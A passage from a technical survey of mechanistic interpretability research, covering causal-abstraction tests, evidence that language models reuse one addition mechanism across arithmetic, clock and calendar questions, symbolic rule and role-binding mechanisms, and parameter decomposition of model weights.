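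In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check almost exhaustively, including one that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One algorithm computes "at least one input is true" and "both inputs are true", and returns true when the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "only the first input is true" and "only the second input is true", and returns true when either holds. When both inputs are true, both intermediate results are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

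The team tested two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both achieved a perfect IIA. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network's activations in 159 different ways. The team also started from the network, looking for parts that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85. On average, each of these circuits had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a series of logical operations.

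As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of fitting algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the benefit levelled off at about four functions.

These results are less damaging to claims about abstractions than the totals suggest, because many of the 159 fits place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Those differences matter for locating a computation, but not for identifying which abstraction the model uses. The serious problem is that two different algorithms both passed.

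XOR is also an unusually weak test. It has four possible inputs and one yes-or-no output, so two algorithms could disagree on only a few swaps. The train question has hundreds of inputs and 48 possible answers, which gives a researcher many more chances to tell her hypotheses apart. Méloux and colleagues would answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show that it does. They trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

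They also question whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a model predict its behaviour equally well, someone who only wants to control the model can use either. The choice definition does require a unique explanation, because if "adds, then subtracts 24" and "moves round a clock" both passed every possible test, there would be no fact about which abstraction the model had selected.

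### Limits, new inputs and simplicity

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter's theorem and agree that a network implements every algorithm if every mapping is allowed, but they think few of these claims explain anything. People want an explanation of a network because they have seen only a small sample of its behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, and a mapping that only reproduces the cases already seen does not help with that.

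This is a reason to limit the mapping even if not all networks store information along straight lines. If later layers can easily read a quantity, the network can plausibly use it for new inputs. A rotation is a fair first guess at what later layers can easily read, though the appropriate limit may differ between kinds of networks and tasks. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it came from the mapping.

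Testing a learned mapping on new inputs can also help show whether the model uses the abstraction. When Sutter and colleagues learned their mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA collapsed, which suggests that the mapping had memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a more encouraging result from Huang and others, who found that locating a variable with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a task of judging whether a price lies between two numbers might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. In the train example, a researcher could learn the mapping on train journeys and test it on ferries, night shifts and other numbers.

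Testing on new inputs would not have exposed the false carry, because it also worked on sums that were not used in the search. Removing the supposed variable exposed it. Testing on new inputs detects memorised cases, while removing the variable detects activations that can change an answer but normally play no part in it.

Appealing to simplicity is the least decisive reply. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that learning systems tend to find compact, general solutions, so a compact algorithm is more likely to be the one a network learned. For example, the small network trained on addition modulo 113 first memorised its sums and later learned a rule. But Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to dismiss a rival explanation.

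Simplicity also depends on what the model has already learned. Clock addition takes one step and the plain sum takes two, but a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary arithmetic may more easily reuse the plain sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama does this for cyclic quantities. A simple hypothesis is therefore worth testing early, but its simplicity is a poor reason to accept it.

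None of these replies fixes a gap in IIA that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. The score uses only the algorithm's final output after a swap and ignores the algorithm's variables and how they connect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose steps also match the model's. To test the steps of the plain-sum hypothesis, a researcher could swap in a sum of 30 and check whether the activations that later hold the clock position change from 5 to 6 before the model answers.

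Mistakes provide another test. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for part of a system to represent something: the part must carry the information, the system must use it, and the part must be able to get it wrong. If the model wrongly answers 04:00 and the activations that supposedly hold the sum contain 28, the wrong sum explains the answer. In that case, the model chose the right rule but applied it badly. If those activations contain 29, the error arose later, or the model's answer didn't depend on them.

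### What a finding has to show

Before saying that a model uses an abstraction, a researcher should be able to show that:

- she named the rule, the inputs it covers and its most plausible rivals before running the swaps
- the model's answers match the rule on pairs where the rivals give different answers, with a separate score for those pairs
- the mapping is simple, and the same search does much worse on an untrained network
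- the match holds for numbers, wordings and situations that the search did not include
- removing the activations harms tasks that need the rule more than it harms other tasks
- when the model makes a mistake, the value in those activations often explains it
- if she also claims that the model selected the rule, some swap makes the model apply a different rule to the same information

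## Whether models reuse one abstraction across different tasks

A researcher who shows that a model answers the train question by adding 22 and 7 and then converting 29 to 05:00 still doesn't know whether it uses the same addition to total a restaurant bill or find a delivery date. If the model has a separate mechanism for each task, "addition" is only the researcher's name for several unrelated processes. The choice definition would then lose much of its appeal, which depends on models applying a limited set of abstractions to many kinds of information.

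### The same addition for clocks, calendars and sums

The first addition mechanisms researchers understood in detail came from tiny networks. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained one to add modulo 113, and it represented numbers as points on circles and added by rotating around them. Other researchers later found that large models also arrange the months of the year and the days of the week in circles. This suggested that a model finds the month six months after August by starting at August and moving six steps around a circle of 12. Weekdays would need a circle of seven and hours a circle of 24, so each kind of question would have its own abstraction.

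*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B does something else. The researchers asked it questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?", and gave it plain sums of numbers up to 100. For intervals no longer than a full cycle, Llama got 82 percent of month questions, 92 percent of weekday questions and 97 percent of hour questions right.

For each of the four tasks, the researchers searched separately for the activations that held the starting point, the interval and the answer. In every task, the model combined the two inputs in the feed-forward part of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before that point, swapping activations could change the starting month or the interval on its own. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the answer worked. The activations for months formed a circle where the prompt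 named the month, but at the end of the prompt, no such circle for the answer appeared reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

Two tasks can use the same layer without sharing a computation, so the researchers moved activations from one task to another. When they inserted the layer-18 activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", because the fourteenth month is the second month of the next year. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made Llama complete an unrelated sum with 14. Patches in this direction gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100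 too high, such as 114. They never made the model complete a sum with a month.

The patches also suggest that, in the train question, Llama holds 29 rather than 5 in layer 18 and turns it into 05:00 later. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so a model that held only a position in the calendar would treat them alike. Llama gave different numbers for the two when the researchers moved the activations into a plain sum. The same happened with hours and weekdays.

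How the model uses the sum after layer 18 depends on the prompt. The number 14 becomes February in a question about months and stays 14 in a sum. This is close to selecting an abstraction in the sense of the choice definition, because the model applies different rules to the same information depending on the question. The researchers did not analyse how the model converts the sum, though this seems to be its weaker step. Most of its errors came from questions that run past the end of a cycle, such as two months after December. Patches still revealed the correct sum in 63 percent of the month questions that Llama got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October. Llama was also bad at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it doesn't seem to have a general method for modular addition that it could have applied to clocks.

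### How 28 neurons add

Much of this shared addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the feed-forward neurons in layer 18. The researchers looked for neurons that write mainly to the activations that carry the answer. They found 28 for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons in the three smaller groups were also among the 28. Blanking the 28 cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent. Blanking all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

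These neurons do use circles, but with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 7, 12 or 24. On the circle of 10 steps, 29 is at position 9 and 5 is at position 5, so the model can tell them apart. On a circle of 24 steps, both would be at position 5. The circle of 100 steps could in principle distinguish all the numbers up to 100 alone, but 29 and 30 are less than four degrees apart on it, while they are on opposite sides of the circle of two steps. When the researchers blanked the two neurons that handle odd and even sums, the model's predictions shifted towards the numbers next to the right answer.

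One neuron in the group of 10 steps responds to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00, because it responds only to the last digits, 6 and 7. The researchers also used directions they had found with plain sums to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to amplify the signal tenfold. These results would be hard to explain if each task had its own adder. But the evidence comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and only from questions that move forwards in time.

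### Addition in tables and journal citations

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also does addition in less obvious places. The model adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a separate calculation of the last digit, which comes from features that work like entries in an addition table. One of these features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

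Many of the other passages that activated this feature contained no explicit sum. One was a table of astronomical observations that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest observation had started at minute 6, so the next number, its end time, was likely to be 45. Others were citations in scientific papers. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

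The model can also use a sum without stating it. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", its features for adding 4 and 5 push it towards saying "9". Other features respond to the multiplication in the expression, and when these are active, the 9 also feeds into later steps that lead to 27.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method worked on them, so the examples show that reuse happens but not how common it is. The researchers also do not explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add. In terms of the choice definition, they traced how Haiku applies an abstraction but not how it selects one.

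### Patterns that hold for any words

A rule such as "repeat the first item" can apply to anything, whereas addition applies only to numbers or things that a model can treat as numbers. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-70B on two such general rules, ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. Each prompt gave two complete examples made of random tokens and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95 percent of the time. In the three stages described earlier, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn it back into a token.

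Their main test needed two prompts that differ in the rule but not in the answer. In a shortened version, the first prompt is "lamp river lamp, spoon cloud" and the second is "river lamp lamp, cloud spoon". The first follows ABA and the second ABB, and the next word in both is "spoon". A head that carries only the word "lamp", or only the answer "spoon", is therefore the same in both runs, and patching it from the second run into the first should change nothing. A head that carries the rule should make the model repeat the second item of the first prompt and answer "cloud", which is wrong in both of the original prompts. They scored each head by

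s = Δ(patched run) − Δ(normal run)

where Δ is how much the model favours "cloud" over "spoon". If the model normally favours "spoon" by 5 points and the patch makes it favour "cloud" by 3, s is 3 − (−5) = 8.

Only a small share of the heads had a sizeable effect. The symbol abstraction heads acted at the last word of each complete example and attended back to the matching word, which is the first in ABA and the second in ABB. The symbolic induction heads acted at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues ran a second test that kept the rule and swapped the two words of the unfinished example. The heads that responded carried the word itself. After further tests in which they removed heads, the researchers concluded that the three stages are necessary and sufficient for the task.

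Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for similar patterns in other models using two vocabularies with no words in common. The rule ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the two versions had more similar activations, and a probe trained to name the rule in one vocabulary worked better on the other. The words themselves were harder to read from the activations in these layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing the attention heads they had classed as combining information, which were most common in the middle layers, reduced accuracy the most. But they had chosen these heads using a general measure of how heads interact, so the result does not show that the heads carried the rules.

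Both studies show that a rule can be independent of the words it applies to. They don't show whether several tasks share the rule, because completing patterns of this sort is a single task.

### Binding words to roles

Many tasks depend on knowing which word does what. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so adding up one vector for each word would give the same result for both sentences. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could pair each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. In a toy version, "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, the subject goes in the first slot and the object in the second. The two sentences then become (2, 5) and (5, 2). The general formula is

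E = W · (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, while W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), Smolensky and three colleagues test whether ordinary networks develop this arrangement without being designed to. They guess a set of roles, fit the formula to a model's activations, and then replace the activations with the formula's output. If the model still answers correctly, the formula has captured what the model needs.

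They did this most thoroughly with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, replacing its activations at every layer throughout each problem. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. With the best set of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on every task.

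The formula also predicts the effect of editing only one pair of filler and role. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the network should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. When the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent. A word's identity was stored mostly at its own position, but changing its role required edits at many positions.

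A network could pass these tests by memorising a separate vector for every pair, such as "polite, describing the subject". To check for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula with some pairs left out, then tested it on those pairs. If the network had memorised the pairs, the formula could do no better than guess which missing word goes where, which succeeds one time in six when three words are missing. The formula did much better than that on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic.

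There is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses the same kind of structure in logic, programming and language, but weaker evidence that the tasks share particular roles. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each task, and roles designed for the task worked better than general ones based on word order. The vector for "subject" in the passive task may or may not resemble the one in the task about questions.

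The formula is also only approximate. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fits a similar formula to simple sentences and reports that it matches language models less closely than it matches models built to represent whole sentences. McCoy and colleagues think networks come close to symbolic structure without reaching it. Lawrence and Maasch require exactness, so they would not count that as reasoning.

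### Moving an operation from one task to another

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) studied more directly whether a model reuses an abstraction across tasks, carrying out part of the programme that Eberle and colleagues had proposed. They sorted the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4 into 50 clusters while it worked on competition mathematics, logic puzzles, route-finding and the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities). Many clusters matched a recognisable operation, such as going to the nearest unvisited city or checking a result. They averaged the output of 35 attention heads over each cluster to get a vector for the operation, then added that vector to the model's activations.

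Adding the vector for "nearest neighbour" raised the share of routes built that way by up to 56 percent, and adding the vector for "generate a path" more than doubled the number of routes the model tried. These are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so a typical injection has a smaller effect. The effects were also not very specific, since the "nearest neighbour" vector doubled the number of words related to checking.

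The clearest transfer between tasks used two vectors from a simple exercise in which the model had to name either the first or the last point on a path. The researchers added these vectors just after Phi-4 had written down a route while solving a travelling salesperson problem. The "first point" vector made the model mention the first city of the route more often, but not the last, and the "last point" vector had the opposite effect, so each operation kept its meaning in the new task. Vectors from competition mathematics also changed how Phi-4 planned routes. But the two that the paper names, "spatial reasoning" and "plan the final answer", both led to more routes and more use of the nearest-neighbour method, so they may only have made the model work more thoroughly.

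In another experiment, Lippl and colleagues added the vectors for two operations, one that picks out the last point on a path and one that picks out the option with the higher reward. Llama-3-8B could find the last point with the highest reward after seeing examples, but not without them. With the summed vector, it did almost as well without examples as with them. The same method failed in some of the other models they tested.

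Injecting a vector shows that it can make a model carry out an operation, but not that the model normally relies on it. Testing whether it does would require removing the vector and measuring which tasks the model does worse on. Lippl and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for computing distances made the model less likely to compute them, but they report this only for the salesperson problem.

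### The case for many narrow heuristics

Such results could also mean that models have large collections of narrow rules that overlap enough to look like general abstractions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this reading. It studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

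Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find the parts of the model that matter for simple arithmetic, then examined the neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to explain most of the model's correct answers. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron can identify 158, but their small contributions add up until 158 has the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". A program that compared neurons with a list of such patterns could classify 91 percent of the important ones.

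Blanking all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. Blanking the neurons that should matter for one particular problem reduced accuracy much more than blanking the same number of other neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, blanking 25 such neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

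Pythia's training history also fits the heuristic reading. Nikankin and colleagues examined the model at intervals from the point where it first became good at arithmetic. They found that it depended on heuristics from the start and accumulated them gradually, with no late switch to a general rule like the one in Nanda's small network. For each of the four operations, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons were unique to that operation, which limits how much addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can share.

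Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found differences within addition itself. If a model has one procedure for adding, it should use the same circuit for short and long numbers. Sun divided addition into 64 kinds of problem, according to whether each number had one to eight digits. For each kind, he measured the importance of every connection e in Google's Gemma-2-2b as

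c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures how well the model does. He then ranked the 79,000 or so connections by importance for each kind of problem and compared the rankings. Counting two kinds as equivalent when the correlation between their rankings was at least 0.6, he found about five families. Problems whose first number was much longer formed one family, and those whose second number was much longer formed another.

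Since a + b equals b + a, a model that had grasped addition should do equally well on both. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Sun concludes that the model neither follows this property of addition nor builds long sums systematically out of short ones.

However, the number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 kinds belong to a single family, which Sun takes as a sign that they share some components. As the threshold approaches 1, each kind becomes its own family. The rankings also cover the whole computation, including how the model reads the digits. A model could use different circuits to read numbers of different lengths and still pass the results to the same adder.

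### Findings that separate the two readings

The two readings differ less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to odd sums is a narrow heuristic on its own, but it is also the two-step circle of *Arithmetic in the Wild*. If one group of neurons detects that a sum ends in 9 and another detects that it lies between 25 and 34, together they identify 29. Haiku combines its rough total and its last digit in much the same way. A general procedure can consist of narrow parts, as long as together they cover every case. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence that single neurons are crude therefore does not rule out that the neurons together form an abstraction. The important questions are whether the model uses the same parts for different tasks and whether those parts work on cases that training did not cover.

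The patches between tasks are the strongest evidence of reuse. If the model had learned its rules for months separately from arithmetic, there would be no reason to expect activations from a month task to make it complete a sum with 14. The shared neurons are further evidence, because two separate adders might store their results in the same format but would not need the same 28 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare sums such as "226 − 68 =", so their experiments could not have detected this kind of reuse.

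Errors can also help distinguish the two readings. A general adder followed by a separate conversion should sometimes get the sum right and the month wrong, as Llama did in most of the failures that the researchers patched. The heuristic reading predicts less consistent results, depending on which rules cover a problem. But Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, though they promoted the right answer less strongly.

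Accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, by contrast, tells us almost nothing. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed this by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, so that they could control what the networks had seen. To find out whether a network used the abstract rule, they averaged its activations at the third word of the example, once for each rule, and then exchanged one average for the other in new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then switched to the answer required by the other rule. They measured it when each network first reached 95 percent accuracy:

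| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks trained with 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly, but the swap hardly affected them. They had apparently learned a shortcut based on which words tend to appear where. Networks learned the abstract mechanism instead when they were trained on more rules, with more words, or long after they had become accurate.

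Li and Webb also made the shortcut easier by having some words appear only as A and others only as B. All the networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but as the share of such words rose from zero to 100 percent, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to nearly zero. They then tested the networks on problems that swapped these words' roles. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary and fully fixed roles failed, while those with larger vocabularies did well.

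The network's design mattered much less than the data. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols left the flip rate at 90 to 100 percent, and the abstract mechanism appeared even in simple feed-forward networks without attention. The transformers that Li and Webb trained also applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and instead rotated the activations at the last position to bring the right word to the front. Two models can have the same abstraction but implement it with different components.

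If this result holds for large models, the two readings may each be right about different abstractions. A language model encounters addition in many settings, such as bills, dates, tables and citations, so rules tied to one setting would work poorly. It encounters sums of an eight-digit and a two-digit number much less often, so one would then expect Sun's separate families. Li and Webb's networks are tiny and learned a single task, so this remains a conjecture for large models.

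Questions that run backwards in time would test this. If a train arrives at 05:00 after a 7-hour journey, a model can find the departure time by subtracting 7 from 5 and converting −2 to 22:00. *Arithmetic in the Wild* covered only forward questions, and Nikankin and colleagues found that many of the neurons for subtraction are not important for addition. A researcher could patch activations from "5 − 7 =" into the train question. An answer of 22:00 would mean that clock questions share subtraction, as well as addition, with plain arithmetic, and that the same conversion to a time of day can follow both.

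## Splitting a model's weights into separate mechanisms

Llama uses the same 28 neurons for calendar questions and plain sums, which is good evidence that a large model reuses an abstraction. But the study that found them tested only sums, months, weekdays and hours, so it did not show what else these neurons do when the model writes poetry or code. If they also serve many other purposes, they are not a separate mechanism for addition. To show that addition is a distinct part of the model, a researcher has to find it in the weights, because activations exist only while the model processes an input.

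### Why a circuit seen in activations is not yet a stored circuit

A circuit found by patching or ablation describes which components mattered on the tested prompts. Another set of prompts might reveal a different circuit, and the researcher may be unable to tell whether the two circuits are separate mechanisms or the same one.

Replacement models, like the one Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, have a related problem. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that a replacement model computes with functions of a different form from the original network's, which makes it hard to relate to the network's weights. The features also depend on how many the researcher allows, since a larger replacement model tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. A small replacement model might have one feature for addition,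 while a larger one has separate features for adding dates and adding bills. That difference would not show how many mechanisms for addition the original model has.

A stored circuit would be a part of the weights that the model needs whenever an input requires the abstraction. On other inputs, removing some or all of that part should not change the model's predictions. Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into such parts. Most of the work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

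### Two mechanisms in one matrix

The smallest useful piece of a weight matrix reads one direction of the incoming vector and writes one direction of the outgoing vector. If V is the direction it reads and U the direction it writes, its output for an input x is

U · (V · x)

where V · x is a single number, the strength of the piece's response. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to describe.

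For example, a tiny network might have a matrix with two rows of two weights:

W = [3, 1; 4, −2]

Suppose that only multiples of (1, 1) and of (1, −1) ever reach this matrix. It turns (1, 1) into (4, 2) and (1, −1) into (2, 6). It is also the sum of two rank-one pieces:

A = [2, 2; 1, 1] and B = [1, −1; 3, −3]

A alone turns (1, 1) into (4, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0). B alone turns (1, −1) into (2, 6) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). Deleting or halving B therefore leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. This separation isn't visible in the individual weights, because both mechanisms use all four. Setting the 3 to zero, for instance, changes the output for (1, 1) to (1, 2) and the output for (1, −1) to (−1, 6).

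The matrix is also the sum of its two columns, [3, 0; 4, 0] and [0, 1; 0, −2], but with this split every input needs both pieces. Adding up to the original weights is therefore not enough to single out A and B. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that meet four requirements:

- Together they sum to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the predictions unchanged.
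- Each piece is as simple as possible.

### The training objective

In a real network nobody knows the pieces in advance, so researchers find them by training. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ Uᵢ Vᵢᵀ + Δ, summed over all pieces i

where Uᵢ Vᵢᵀ is the matrix that reads Vᵢ and writes Uᵢ, and Δ is whatever the pieces fail to capture. A second network learns to predict the causal importance gᵢ(x) of each piece on each input x. This is 1 if the model cannot do without the piece and 0 if it can. A mask mᵢ then sets how much of the piece remains:

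mᵢ = gᵢ(x) + (1 − gᵢ(x)) · rᵢ

Here rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always remains whole, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between absent and whole. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. If W′(r) is the matrix built from the masked pieces and f gives the model's predictions, the goal is

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W), for every possible r

In the small example, A has an importance of 1 on the input (1, 1) and B has an importance of 0. The masked matrix A + r · B maps this input to (4, 2) for every r.

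The full training objective, which researchers minimise, has five terms:

L = β₁ · L_adversarial + β₂ · L_random + β₃ · L_importance + β₄ · L_frequency + β₅ · L_remainder

The β's set how much each term counts. The first two terms use KL divergence, which *Thought Anchors* applied to final answers, to measure how far the masked model's predictions move from the original's. L_random uses random r's. L_adversarial uses a search procedure, called the adversary, to look for the r's that increase this divergence the most. L_importance adds up the importances of all the pieces, each raised to a power p, and L_remainder is the average of the squared numbers in Δ.

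L_frequency discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one rank-one piece. It multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of positions in a batch of text where the model needs the piece. If the model needs a merged piece at 500 positions, the penalty before averaging is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484. If the model instead needs two separate pieces at 250 positions each, their combined penalty is about 3,986. L_importance is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating them.

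The requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination does the most to prevent false splits. A decomposition of the small matrix could contain two copies of A, one marked as important only in questions about months and the other only in questions about weekdays. The remainder would be B − A, so the pieces would still add up to W. With only the relevant copy present, the output for (1, 1) is (4, 2), which is correct. Removing only the remainder leaves both copies, and the output becomes (8, 4). The false split therefore passes a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once but fails one that tries other combinations. In principle, the method could show whether a model has one adder or several.

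### From attributions to an adversary

Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed far too much memory for anything but toy models. Researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would use, and the results were very sensitive to the guess. The method also estimated importance from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the weights and can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

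The second version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), replaced the huge components with rank-one pieces, and the gradients with random masks and a trained predictor of importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network represented five features in two dimensions, so five mechanisms shared a matrix with only two rows. The new method recovered all five almost exactly, while the old one made them about 10 percent too small.

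Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The stochastic method found one component for each function in the matrix leading into the neurons. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 components that worked together on every input, which the three researchers regard as a single mechanism. The attribution-based method had divided that matrix into 100 components, probably because of a poor guess about how many components each input would use.

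Random masks were too weak a test for language models, because there are far too many combinations of pieces to try and a random one is rarely the worst. Bushnaq, Braun and their co-authors found that a decomposition trained only with random masks could look sound even though a deliberate search found masks that made its errors worse than random. The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore runs such a search throughout training. It also adds the frequency term and the explicit remainder Δ.

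### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each layer. These 24 matrices contain about 28 million parameters. The rest are in the matrix that converts between tokens and vectors, which they did not decompose.

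The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. At an average position in a text, 205 of them had an importance above zero, about 2 percent of those in use. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in further runs with half to four times as much room. Replacement models trained on the same network used nearly all the room they had, whatever its size.

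The researchers tested how well the pieces reproduce the model by comparing cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces but not the remainder, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the important pieces. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the important pieces still miss a good deal of what it learned.

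The adversarial search for the worst masks found larger gaps. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every weight in the model is zero. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces strongly affect the model's predictions.

Many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the attention part of the second layer, one responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, another to "it", and others to conjunctions, words about time, or the openings of scientific papers. The researchers gave a language model several passages that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, it succeeded about as often as it did with the features of ordinary replacement models. Not every piece has a clear role. One responds to female names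 and words associated with women, but also to other contexts, including scientific ones.

### Attention across several heads

Most studies of attention treat the head as the unit, as the study of the logic puzzle with a spare rule did. In the four-layer model, most of the attention pieces spread over several heads in the same layer. To see what the pieces do, Bushnaq and colleagues broke each attention score into contributions from pairs of pieces. Leaving out the effect of the distance between the two positions, a head's score is

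score = Σ (x · V_q) · (U_q · U_k) · (V_k · y), summed over all pairs of a query piece q and a key piece k

where x is the vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one. The first and last factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pieces, and the weights fix the middle factor.

In the second layer, one pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. The model needs the pair's query piece on 97 percent of tokens and its key piece on nearly all of them. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

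The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair acts over longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The model thus reuses one piece of its weights for two kinds of attention.

The query piece for verbs like "is" and "seems" is more selective. It responds strongly to "is" in both "it is" and "she is", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because it affects attention only when an earlier word activates a matching key piece, and "she" does not. The mechanism is crude, since it sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

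### Circuits that fail against an adversary

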